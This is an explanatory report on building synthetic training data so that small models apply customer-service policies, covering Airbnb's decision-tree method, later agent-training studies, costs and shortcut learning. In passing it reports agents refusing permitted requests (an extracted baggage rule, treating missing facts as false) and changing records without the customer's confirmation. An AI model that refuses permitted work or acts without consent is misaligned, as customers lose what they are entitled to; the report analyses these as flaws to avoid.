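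3. **Write the chain of thought.** The program already knows which conditions hold and which fail. It lists the conditions in the matched branch and the ones that rule out each of the others.
4. **Assemble the example.** The program converts the trees to ICA pseudocode. The query, facts and pseudocode become the input, and the chain of thought and action ID become the output that the model learns to produce.

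Here is what this procedure might produce if it drew the hospital case from the holiday-home company's logs.

```
INPUT

Request:
My father is in hospital and I can't travel on the 12th.
I'd like to cancel and get my money back.

Facts:
Today: 3 June. Booked: 2 May. Check-in: 12 June.
Paid by: credit card. Pets: none. Hospital letter: on file.

Rules:
IF the guest wants to cancel a booking:
    IF check-in is at least 14 days away:
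        IF the guest paid by gift card:
            DO action 1
    IF the guest has a documented emergency:
        IF the guest paid by credit card:
            DO action 2
IF the guest wants to move a booking:
    IF the guest has a documented emergency:
        IF the guest paid by gift card:
            DO action 3
IF the guest asks about a late charge:
    IF the guest paid by gift card:
        IF the guest is travelling with a dog:
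            DO action 4

OUTPUT TO LEARN

Reasoning:
The guest wants to cancel a booking, has a documented emergency
and paid by credit card, so action 2 applies. Check-in is nine
days away and she did not pay by gift card, so action 1 does not
apply. She does not want to move the booking, so action 3 does
not apply. She is not asking about a late charge, so action 4
does not apply.

Action: 2
```

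The branch for action 2 is the matched branch. The program made the branch for action 1 by replacing both context conditions, and the branch for action 3 by changing the intent and the payment method. The branch for action 4 is unrelated. Irrelevant trees are useful practice because in Airbnb's trial the model had to find the right rule among the three most relevant articles that the software retrieved for each query.

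No company would make its treatment of a family emergency depend on whether the guest paid by credit card, and action 2 is unrelated to A2 in the real policy. The model therefore has to compare the conditions with the facts.

### What is real and what is random

The example is only partly synthetic.

| Part of the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The customer's request | Real logs, anonymized |
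| The facts | Real data returned by the company's systems, anonymized |
| The wording of each condition | The company's knowledge base |
| Which conditions appear together in a branch | Random selection, limited by what must match or fail |
| Which branches appear together in the rules | Random selection |
| The action | An ID with no content |
| The reasoning | Generated from the known matches and mismatches |

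Su and colleagues use real material but say that their data doesn't reflect real business knowledge, because the program replaces the links between conditions and actions with random ones. The original links record what Airbnb requires in a given situation. The researchers assume that "a vast amount of randomly generated data" is still "effective in 'teaching' the LLMs about the format".

The assumption covers only finding the right tree, testing nested conditions and returning an ID, which is narrower than following policies. The small models did, however, become more accurate on real support cases after this training.

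The procedure also depends on determining whether a condition is true, and Su and colleagues don't explain how the program does this. Code can compare a check-in date with a 14-day cutoff, but it can't easily determine whether "I can't travel on the 12th" satisfies "the guest wants to cancel a booking", because the guest might prefer to change the dates. If the program gets this wrong, it produces a confident explanation for the wrong action.

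### Growing trees from a working procedure

Since Su and colleagues published their method in January 2025, other researchers have built training data in which the model must also hold a conversation and use tools. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (*Agentic Qwen*, 2026) built such data at Alibaba to train small models called AgenticQwen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well.

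Their data starts with procedures that have only one path, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming. After each round of training, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the small model's attempts and adds branches to make a "behaviour tree". If the flight is sold out, for example, the agent should look for a train. The instructions to the larger model also ask for branches where the right response isn't to carry out the request:

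- **Clarify**, when the customer has left out something the agent needs, such as an account number.
- **Refuse**, when the policy forbids the action or the customer doesn't qualify.
- **Transfer**, when the case is ambiguous, two rules conflict or the decision is beyond the agent's authority.

The larger model then turns a branch into a task by working out the conditions under which that branch applies and writing the database records, the customer's story and the agent's policy to match. It can also have the customer push for the wrong branch. For example, a standard member might insist on the cash compensation that only gold members get.

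In one generated task, a school coach asks an agent to nominate a basketball player for an all-state team and to update his profile. The policy requires nominees to have a grade average of at least 3.0 and no disciplinary hold. The coach says the academic office has confirmed that the player is eligible, but the records show an average of 2.8 and a hold. The agent should refuse the nomination but still update the profile, and it fails the task if it refuses both requests or carries out both.

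Lyu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model solved it and followed the intended branch. After three rounds, they tested the models on the three parts of τ²-bench and four sets of tasks from BFCL-V4, another test of tool use. The average score rose from 23.8 to 47.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 36.2 to 50.2 for a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.0 for Qwen3-235B.

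The gains are large, but the behaviour trees may not explain all of them, because the roughly 100,000 training examples also included mathematics and web search. The instructions for writing tasks include an example of a flight cancellation outside a 24-hour window without insurance, which resembles a rule in the airline test. But familiarity with airline rules can't explain the whole result, since the 8-billion-parameter model improved most on telecoms, from 7.9% to 53.5%.

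Qwen3-235B also played the customer, simulated the tools and marked the attempts. If it misread a rule, it could write a faulty task and then reward the same mistake. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one family of models may introduce bias. The public tests have their own answer keys, so lenient marking during training can't have inflated the reported scores directly.

### Policies limited to facts that exist

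A model that invents policies may write a rule the agent can't apply, such as a refund for premium members when the database doesn't record who is a premium member. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by creating the database first. The model that writes the policy gets a summary of the database and may mention only the fields and relationships in it. A second model, the Policy Auditor, then compares the policy with the database and corrects any rule that breaks this restriction.

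For each tool, the policy lists what must be true before the agent uses it, which inputs it accepts, when the request succeeds or fails, and what the tool changes. Another model writes the tools as code that enforces these rules, and automatic tests check it for errors. The software then runs each planned series of tool calls to confirm the task is possible.

Finally, a simulated customer talks to an agent to produce the training conversation. The customer's first message mentions only the immediate problem, such as trouble getting into a building, so the agent has to ask for the other details. This gives the trained model practice in asking questions, which Airbnb's examples don't provide.

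Sun and colleagues discarded a conversation if it failed any of several checks, including those on the tool calls, the final database and the agent's behaviour towards the customer. They rejected 4,299 samples, about 31.5% by their count. The most common problem was that the agent changed a record without first getting the customer's confirmation. Training on these conversations would have taught the model to skip that step.

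Supervised fine-tuning on about 11,500 conversations raised Qwen3-14B's score on τ²-bench from 36.1% to 79.1%. A version trained only on single-service tasks scored 71.2%. Sun and colleagues credit the difference to tasks that combine two services, such as booking a medical appointment and then filing an insurance claim. But the full set also had nearly twice as many conversations as the single-service set, so the extra data may have helped whatever kind of tasks it contained.

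The restriction to existing facts also has a drawback, because it rules out the disputed-payment problem, where the policy depends on a record the agent can't open. A real company may have such a rule, and a model trained on this data would have had no practice in recognising one. "Documented emergency" would be allowed only if the database had a field for it, so the model wouldn't have to judge the letter.

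| | Airbnb | AgenticQwen | AgentSkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the conditions | Company knowledge base | Written by a large model | Written by a large model, using only fields in the database |
| How the rules fit together | At random | As branches of a plausible procedure | As a policy for a simulated service |
| How the model gets the facts | All in the prompt | From tools and a simulated customer | From tools and a simulated customer |
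| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Main check on the data | The program builds the answer in | A strong model must solve the task along the intended branch | Software runs the tool calls, and further checks reject faulty conversations |

The reported scores don't show which design is best, because the test set-ups seem to have differed too much for a direct comparison. Before any of this training, the same model, Qwen3-8B, scored 7.9% on the telecoms tasks in the tests by Lyu and colleagues and 23.5% in those by Sun and colleagues.

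### Choosing real or invented conditions

A company that generates its own training data first has to decide how much of it to take from real policies. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) started with IBM's business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 separate rules. They wrote situations that complied with a rule, broke it or needed more information, then had language models produce more. These examples teach the content of the rules, so IBM would need new ones whenever a rule changed.

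Invented rules are easier to vary than real ones. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect when a chatbot breaks whatever policy a company gives it. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies. They tested the models on rules that weren't in the training set.

However, success on new invented rules may not carry over to real ones. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing an answer. The training examples came in pairs that differed in one condition that changed the right action, such as whether a payment request was made before or after a deadline. On invented rules it hadn't seen, the model got both cases right in 98.7% of pairs, up from 30% before training.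 On 36 short questions about real insurance, policy and contract rules, it scored 50% both before and after training.

Adding real text didn't solve the problem. Rajput and colleagues replaced 40% of the invented-rule examples with questions about real privacy policies, and accuracy on two sets of contract questions was 9 and 16 points lower than with training on invented rules alone. Either the added privacy questions or the loss of invented rules could have caused the drop. Their model also processes the rules and the possible actions separately to save time, which may make the rules harder to apply. The result is a reason for caution with any model, but it doesn't show that Airbnb's method would fail the same way.

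The evidence for using realistic facts is stronger. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, trained a small model on decisions from more than 1,000 published procedures for agents. One version learned from what tools returned when an agent carried out tasks, and another from descriptions written by a language model. The first was right 83.8% of the time on new decisions from similar runs, compared with 65.0% for the second. On customer-service decisions from SOPBench, the gap was much smaller, 93.5% against 91.7%, perhaps because those facts are tidier. The holiday-home company should therefore use booking records in their original form, including irrelevant fields.

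### How many wrong branches, and which ones

Su and colleagues don't report how many divergent branches they added, but they capped training examples at 4,096 tokens, so their trees were far smaller than the 50,000-token policies some companies use. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a more systematic approach for a model that must carry out one instruction among several. Each example appears in versions with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, and the correct output is the same in every version. Most of Hoover and colleagues' policies were short, with a median of three rules, but some had more than 80.

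A company can set the range by measuring its own prompts. If its software usually retrieves three articles with five branches each, training examples with only four branches in total would be too easy.

The kind of wrong branch probably matters more than the number of wrong branches. Su and colleagues define a divergent branch as one in which "more than one node" fails to match, although they may have meant at least one. The example above follows the stricter reading, so the model can reject each wrong branch after spotting either of two mismatches. In the real cancellation policy, every wrong branch for the guest with the letter fails on exactly one condition. The company should include branches that fail on only one condition, and pairs of cases, like those of Rajput and colleagues, in which changing one fact changes the action.

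### Cases that no rule covers

Every example in Airbnb's procedure has a matching branch, but the generator can easily produce examples without one. If it deletes the branch for action 2 from the example above, no rule fits the guest, and the correct output becomes "no rule applies". The company's software can then pass her case to a person. Li and colleagues add "none of the above" to the options for every decision in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*.

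A missing fact needs a different label from a false one. If the generator removes the line about the hospital letter, the guest may still have one, so the correct output is to ask her. If the line reads "Hospital letter: none", the branch for action 2 fails. Training data that treats missing facts as false would teach the model to refuse guests without asking, which is the mistake the company wants to fix.

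These examples shouldn't be so common that the model starts to refer ordinary cases. The company can check for this by testing each incomplete example alongside the complete original, so that a model scores well only if it refers the first and answers the second.

### Who checks the labels

Even when the program builds the right answer in advance, a random branch can also fit the facts by accident. If the program added "check-in is less than 14 days away" and "the guest paid by credit card" as conditions for a fifth action, the guest would qualify for both that and action 2. The program should therefore test every branch against the facts after building the tree, and discard the example unless the number of matches is what the label requires.

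Code can check conditions on dates, amounts and payment methods, but conditions that depend on meaning need a model or a person. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time and then combined the answers, because models are more accurate on single rules than on a whole policy. Three people reviewed 743 of the harder examples. Their agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

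Another way to check labels is to ask a model each question twice. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the options the second time and kept the 89.2% of examples where both answers matched. This removes labels that change with the order, but a model that misunderstands a condition will probably give the same wrong answer twice. The filter may also remove some of the hardest cases, which are often the most useful for training.

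The holiday-home company could use code to label everything that depends on dates or payments and have staff review a sample of the rest. The sample should include plenty of borderline documents, such as a text message from a relative. If the reviewers disagree about one of these, the company needs to settle the policy before training a model on the answer.

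## Fine-tuning on the generated data and reading the gain

Su and colleagues used their generated examples to fine-tune the two open models they had already tested on ICA rules, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They trained on eight Nvidia A100 processors and went through the data five times. They tried both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones. They kept whichever version did better, but don't report which that was or how many examples they used.

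They then tested the models on labelled support conversations, with the rules in ICA format. Models 1 and 2, the large unnamed models, were not fine-tuned.

| Model | CoT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.51 | 0.61 | 5.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 12.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Mixtral-8x7B | No | 0.61 | 0.67 | 11.3 s | 4.7 s |
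| Mixtral-8x7B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.86 | 20.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Model 1 | No | 0.70 | – | 16.6 s | – |
| Model 1 | Yes | 0.92 | – | 46.4 s | – |
| Model 2 | No | 0.67 | – | 15.9 s | – |
| Model 2 | Yes | 0.89 | – | 44.2 s | – |

Most of Mistral-7B's improvement came before fine-tuning. With CoT, it scored 0.23 on the original rich text, 0.70 on the ICA format and 0.85 after fine-tuning. The format therefore added 47 points and fine-tuning added another 15. Fine-tuning still halved the remaining errors, from 30 in 100 to 15.

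Fine-tuning didn't replace written reasoning, since the fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.61 without CoT, worse than the untuned model with CoT. With CoT, the fine-tuned model came within seven points of Model 1, but it still made 15 errors per 100 cases, compared with eight for Model 1.

Both fine-tuned models answered in less than half the time, mainly because they wrote less. The generated examples have short chains of thought, and the models learned to write short ones too.

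This change in style may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Su and colleagues limited the models' answers to 512 tokens. If the limit also applied in the accuracy test, an untuned model that reasoned at length could have reached it before giving an action ID, and failed a case it had worked out correctly. To separate the two effects, they could have trained another copy of Mistral-7B on equally short answers to unrelated questions. If that copy also improved, some of the 15 points would come from learning to answer briefly rather than from learning to read decision trees.

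### The trial with support staff

Su and colleagues also tried the models with Airbnb's support staff. While staff dealt with a customer, the software suggested an action based on the conversation so far. The researchers randomly assigned staff and cases to four groups, each with more than 5,000 cases, and measured how long staff spent on each case.

| Suggestions from | Offline accuracy | Response time | Change in handling time |
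|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | Baseline |
| Model 1 with CoT | 0.92 | 46.4 s | +3% |
| Model 1 without CoT | 0.70 | 16.6 s | −3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B with CoT | 0.85 | 4.5 s | −13% |

Model 1 with CoT, the most accurate model, made staff slightly slower, probably because they had to wait for it. If a case takes ten minutes without suggestions, the fine-tuned model would save 78 seconds and Model 1 with CoT would add 18, a difference of 96 seconds. Each suggestion from Model 1 with CoT took about 42 seconds longer to arrive than one from the fine-tuned model, so waiting for two or three per case would account for the whole difference. Model 1 without CoT was quicker, but it was wrong in 30% of the offline cases, and wrong suggestions also slow staff down.

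The published results have no confidence intervals, but these can be roughly estimated. If the standard deviation of handling times is about equal to their average, then with 5,000 cases per group the margin of error on each comparison is about four percentage points. It would be wider if some staff were much faster than others. The 13% saving is well outside that margin, but the two 3% changes could be due to chance.

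The trial also can't show how much of the saving came from fine-tuning. Su and colleagues excluded models with accuracy below 70% because earlier experiments had shown that poor suggestions affected handling time. The untuned Mistral-7B with CoT met the cut-off, scoring exactly 0.70 and answering in 12 seconds, but they left it out because they had room for only four groups. It might also have saved some time.

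A shorter handling time doesn't show that staff took the right action. At the holiday-home company, a member of staff who accepts a suggestion of A4 can take just three minutes to refuse the guest who has the letter. Asking for the letter, reading it and passing her case on takes longer, so a company that measured only handling time would prefer the wrong suggestion. Su and colleagues argue that inaccurate suggestions lead to wrong solutions and longer conversations, which is probably true when the customer objects or the member of staff notices the mistake. But some customers accept a wrong refusal, and few complain about a refund they weren't entitled to. To measure correct actions, Airbnb would have needed reviewers to check a sample of closed cases from each group.

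### What the Airbnb results leave open

Several other results would help a company decide whether to copy the method.

- Su and colleagues' test set is of unknown size. If it had 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral-7B's gain with CoT would run from about 7 to 23 points, and the interval for Mixtral's from about −3 to 11. Mistral-7B's gain is therefore probably real, but Mixtral's could be chance.
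- They didn't train a model on Airbnb's real decision trees for comparison. Random trees might teach as much as real ones, or they might be a cheap substitute that gives up several points.
- They didn't test policies whose conditions were missing from the generator's pool. The models may therefore have practised on the exact wording of conditions that later appeared in the test. A company with different policies can't assume the same gain.
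- They don't break down the errors by branch, so the 0.85 could hide a rare branch like A3 that the model always gets wrong.

Airbnb has also trained models on real cases, but to retrieve articles and suggest replies. In the pilot by Zhao and colleagues, feedback from US support staff improved the precision of article retrieval by 14.8% and the helpfulness of suggested replies by 8.4%. Staff adopted the suggestions 4.5% more often. These figures don't measure the choice of action, so they can't replace the missing comparison with real trees.

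Analysts quoted by Morningstar report that Airbnb's support cost per booking fell by 17% in a year, largely because of AI. That saving is not evidence that training on random trees helps, because Su and colleagues say that Airbnb does not and will not use their system in its products.

### Training on requests that the policy forbids

Newer studies have trained small models on whole conversations that include tool use. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), from the software company SAP, focuses on edge cases, where the customer asks for something the policy forbids or makes a claim the records contradict. In one generated task, a passenger says her flight has already left or been badly disrupted, and asks to cancel and rebook. The airline's records list the flight as available, so the agent has to check its status before offering her anything.

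A language model first extracts the rules from the agent's policy and keeps the five most important. Five rules can be combined in 32 ways, including one in which the request challenges none of them. The model discards contradictory combinations. For each remaining combination, the software finds suitable records in a simulated database, and a model writes the customer's request and a list of what the agent should do. A final check confirms that the records exist and that the expected response is possible.

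Abichandani and colleagues generated only 15 tasks for each of three tests. GPT-5.4 attempted each task eight times, and its successful conversations became the training examples. The table gives the results on τ²-bench's airline tasks. "Progress" is how much of a task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, averaged over all attempts. TaskBench is an older method that builds tasks from sequences of tool calls without targeting the policy's rules.

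| Model | Untuned | Trained on the benchmark's own examples | Trained on TaskBench tasks | Trained on EDGEGEN tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-e2b | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-e4b | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

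Training on the EDGEGEN tasks improved all six models, while the other two kinds of training made several worse. Abichandani and colleagues think this is because most of the benchmark's own examples end with the agent doing what the customer asked, so a model trained on them has few refusals to learn from. The 42% improvement in the paper's summary is the relative increase in Qwen2.5-3B's score, from 0.26 to 0.37. Even after this training, that model did far worse than an untuned Qwen3.5-4B.

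These results come from ten airline tasks, so a different result on one or two of them could noticeably change a score. An experiment that varied how many rules each request challenged gave erratic results. Judged by its best attempt at each task, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.35 without training, 0.67 after training on requests that challenged one rule, and 0.24 after training on requests that challenged two. There is no obvious reason for a second rule to lower the score so much, and chance may partly explain the drop.

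More data didn't always help. In a separate experiment with 21 airline tasks, Qwen3.5-4B's progress rose from 0.70 to 0.80 with 30 training tasks and fell back to 0.70 with 60. The small Gemma-4-e2b kept improving on generated tasks, from 0.33 without training to 0.58 with 60 training tasks, but on human-written tasks it scored 0.28 both before training and at the end. A company that tested only on its own generated tasks would have seen a large gain and missed that it didn't carry over to human-written ones.

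The training data also contained mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed only six of ten generated airline runs that had counted as complete successes. The other four had loose requirements, missing details or an error by the AI judge. Abichandani and colleagues used the same kind of automatic scoring to choose their training conversations, so some of those were probably wrong too. They also found errors in the extracted rules. One rule forbade baggage beyond the free allowance, although the airline's policy lets passengers pay $50 for each extra bag, so a model trained on it would learn to refuse a permitted request.

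Fine-tuning may not be the best use of such tasks. Abichandani and colleagues also had an AI model revise Gemma-4-e4b's instructions and tool descriptions, guided by results on ten EDGEGEN tasks. This raised Gemma's progress from 0.43 to 0.56, the same gain as from fine-tuning, without changing its weights. The new instructions required the agent to look up the records, check every policy requirement and get the customer's confirmation before making a change. However, the same approach brought no real improvement for GPT-4o mini in the 21-task test.

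### Training in simulated businesses

*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) generated 4,783 simulated businesses in 14 industries. Each business has several computer systems, a set of records, and rules that link the systems. For example, a rule may require the agent to create a record in one system after an event in another. The simulation doesn't create that record itself, and the agent may have to find the rule in a company document. When the agent finishes, a program checks the database.

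Jeong and Yoon trained models with reinforcement learning on 43,300 tasks in these businesses, then tested them on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a separate set of office tasks in eight areas. Qwen3.5-4B's average score rose from 12.3 to 15.7. The model improved in seven of the eight areas, most in email and file storage, but its customer-service score fell from 9.2 to 5.6. That fall may be partly chance, since there were only three test runs before and after training, but there is no sign that the training helped with customer service.

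A better starting model made more difference than the training. The untuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 24.8, nine points more than the trained 4B model. The same training raised its score to 28.1. It needs more memory than the 4B model but not more computation per token, because it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.9 without any of this training, and 36.4 on the customer-service tasks, where the trained 35B model scored 11.1. The GPT-5 figures come from the benchmark's creators, so the set-up may have differed slightly.

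The training improved performance on subjects unrelated to business. Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 45.9 to 56.0. Jeong and Yoon take this as a sign of general learning. But the share of answers cut off by the length limit also fell substantially during training, so the model may simply have become better at finishing its answers. That would help on almost any test, and it resembles the possible effect of shorter answers at Airbnb.

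On τ³-bench, the trained 4B model improved from 48.8% to 58.7% on airline tasks and from 70.4% to 73.6% on retail tasks, but changed little on telecoms. The larger model's telecoms score rose from 49.1% to 68.9%, but its score before training had a standard deviation of 49.8 points over three runs. At least one of those runs must have failed almost completely, which makes the gain hard to interpret.

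A high average can also hide weak policy skills. In *CRMWeaver*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B model at Alibaba on generated questions about sales and support records. They fine-tuned it on nearly 3,000 successful runs by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning and gave the agent a store of written guidelines from earlier tasks. On CRMArena-Pro, a test of business tasks, its average score for business-to-business sales rose from 19.9 to 55.6, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54.1.

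The average combines four skills. Of the eight systems, the trained model scored highest on database questions (73.0) and lowest on policy compliance (27.3). Even GPT-4o mini, which averaged only 21.3, scored 33.8 on the policy tasks. Those tasks include deciding whether a price quote meets the company's rules, while much of the training data involved finding a record by following links between tables. Lai and colleagues don't give the untuned model's policy score, so the training may have raised or lowered it. Either way, the average would mislead a company choosing an agent to apply its refund rules.

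### Whether a small tuned model still pays

In Su and colleagues' trial, a small tuned model was far faster than a large one. Since then, the price of capable models has fallen sharply. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, by about 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*).

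Small open models are still cheaper. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) gives typical hosted prices for the Qwen3 series, assuming four input tokens for every output token. At the same ratio, Luna costs $0.40 per million tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of one request with 4,000 input and 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $0.05 | $0.00025 |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.09 | $0.00045 |
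| Qwen3-14B | $0.16 | $0.00080 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.36 | $0.00180 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.40 | $0.00200 |

A company that used the 8B model instead of Luna would save about 16 cents per 100 requests. With 6,000 calls a day and ten requests per call, that comes to about $93 a day, or $34,000 a year. The saving has to cover the cost of generating the data, training and testing the model, and repeating the work when the model needs replacing. The hosted prices are for untuned models. A company that runs its own tuned copy may have to rent a processor that sits idle at night.

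Errors can easily cost more than the saving. For Airbnb, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B made seven more errors per 100 cases than Model 1 with CoT. If a cheap current model matches Model 1's accuracy, choosing the small tuned model would save 16 cents per 100 cases but add seven errors, and a single wrongful refund for a holiday home would cost far more than 16 cents.

Tests of untuned models also suggest that higher accuracy costs little. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate on 40 tasks by 26.7 percentage points and added 2.7 cents per task, or about ten cents for each additional success. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 14 to 39 points, and at the low end each additional success costs about 19 cents.

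A company that needs a small model can often improve it without training. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) studied seven routine business tasks and found that small models often did badly when they replaced large ones in the same harness. After changes to the harness, a small model could match a large one at 8% of the cost.

Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile for a company with a very high volume of queries and good data of its own. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, replaced Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 with Fin Apex, a model it had trained itself. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Fin resolves 2 million queries a week, and that Intercom based the training on whether real customers' problems were resolved. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes the model as faster and far cheaper than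 the alternatives, and reports that one large customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%.

The gain over other current models was smaller. According to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Fin Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All these figures come from Intercom. An issue can also count as resolved when the agent broke the policy, since a customer who gets an improper refund has no reason to write again. Because Intercom trained on real outcomes, its results don't show that training on randomly assembled rules would work as well.

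A tuned model can also go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Companies that tune a supplier's model also depend on that supplier. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Airbnb's approach avoids this problem because anyone can keep running an open model such as Mistral-7B.

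For most companies, fine-tuning a small model to read policies is no longer the sensible first step. The holiday-home company should start with a cheap, capable model, clearly written rules and a well-designed harness, and measure both errors and response times. Training makes sense if the remaining errors are mistakes in applying rules and the company has a strong reason to use a small model, such as very high volume, a need for instant replies or a ban on sending customer data to a supplier. In that case, it should compare the tuned model with its untuned version and with the cheap larger model, on real cases that people have labelled.

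## Checking for shortcuts learned from generated rules

Suppose the holiday-home company tunes a small model on generated decision trees, and the model then gets 98% of new generated trees right. The model may have reached that score without testing every condition, by relying on some regularity in how the program builds trees that happens to give the same answers. A 2022 experiment shows how misleading such a score can be.

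### Two ways to generate the same puzzles

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice, and the model has to decide whether a further statement follows. For example, suppose Alice is kind and brave, and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and brave, then proud". Proving that she is proud takes two steps, so this puzzle has a depth of two. A program picks the adjectives at random, so common sense doesn't help.

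The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. In the "rules first" method, the program picks facts and rules at random and then works out whether a given statement follows from them. In the "labels first" method, it decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either method can produce any puzzle of this type, and the rules of logic are the same for both. A model that had learned to apply the rules of logic should therefore do well on puzzles from both methods.

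Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 for each depth from zero to six. They trained one copy of BERT on the puzzles from each method and another on a mixture, and held some puzzles back for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
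| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of labels first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of puzzle it was trained on, but its accuracy could fall almost to chance on the other kind. A model trained on both kinds still failed on the deeper puzzles when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method so that more statements could be proved in several ways.

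BERT was large enough for the task, because Zhang and colleagues could set its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Training didn't produce weights that did this.

The cancellation policy is easier than the deeper puzzles because the agent can compare each condition with the facts without first deriving one conclusion from another. But the labels-first model dropped to 66.9% on rules-first puzzles even at a depth of one, so this kind of failure can happen with shallow rules too.

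### How the number of rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a puzzle that help predict the answer without any reasoning. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". That was the answer to 49.9% of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a model could do well on the 80-rule puzzles just by counting rules.

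To test whether BERT was using this feature, the researchers built a balanced set in which about half the answers were "true" for any number of rules up to 80. At a depth of six, the original rules-first model scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5%. A new model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on labels-first puzzles at that depth, versus the original's 57.3%. Counting rules was therefore part of the problem, but most of the gap remained.

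Removing every such feature would be very expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", and p is above one half, the program has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles to get an equal number of "true" and "false" answers without ending up with fewer puzzles of that type. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, p is 0.908, so the program needs about 5.5 times as many. Adding a narrow range for the average length of the rules raises p to 0.975 and the multiple to 20. If the number of rules must also be 58, the multiple is about 56. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many such combinations to find, let alone balance.

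### Larger models and written reasoning

BERT had to answer immediately, but a modern model can write out its reasoning first. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) tested open models of about 30 billion parameters on the same two kinds of puzzle, without training them on either. With written reasoning, Qwen 3 scored over 90% on both. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy fell to chance on labels-first puzzles of depth two or more.

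Written reasoning also helps a model trained only on generated puzzles, but the model still does worse on puzzles generated in a different way. Vompa and Tammet trained tiny models from scratch on rules-first puzzles. When the basic version answered directly, it scored 87.9% on rules-first puzzles and 56.8% on labels-first puzzles. With written reasoning, it scored 95.4% and 81.1%.

A model can learn a shortcut even from examples with correct reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training problems with a planted signal that always agreed with the right answer. In one case, the signal was a number that the model could copy from its own earlier working. When the signal stopped predicting the answer, models trained on chains of thought often followed the signal anyway. Airbnb's examples include a chain of thought, which probably reduces the risk of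 shortcuts but can't rule them out.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

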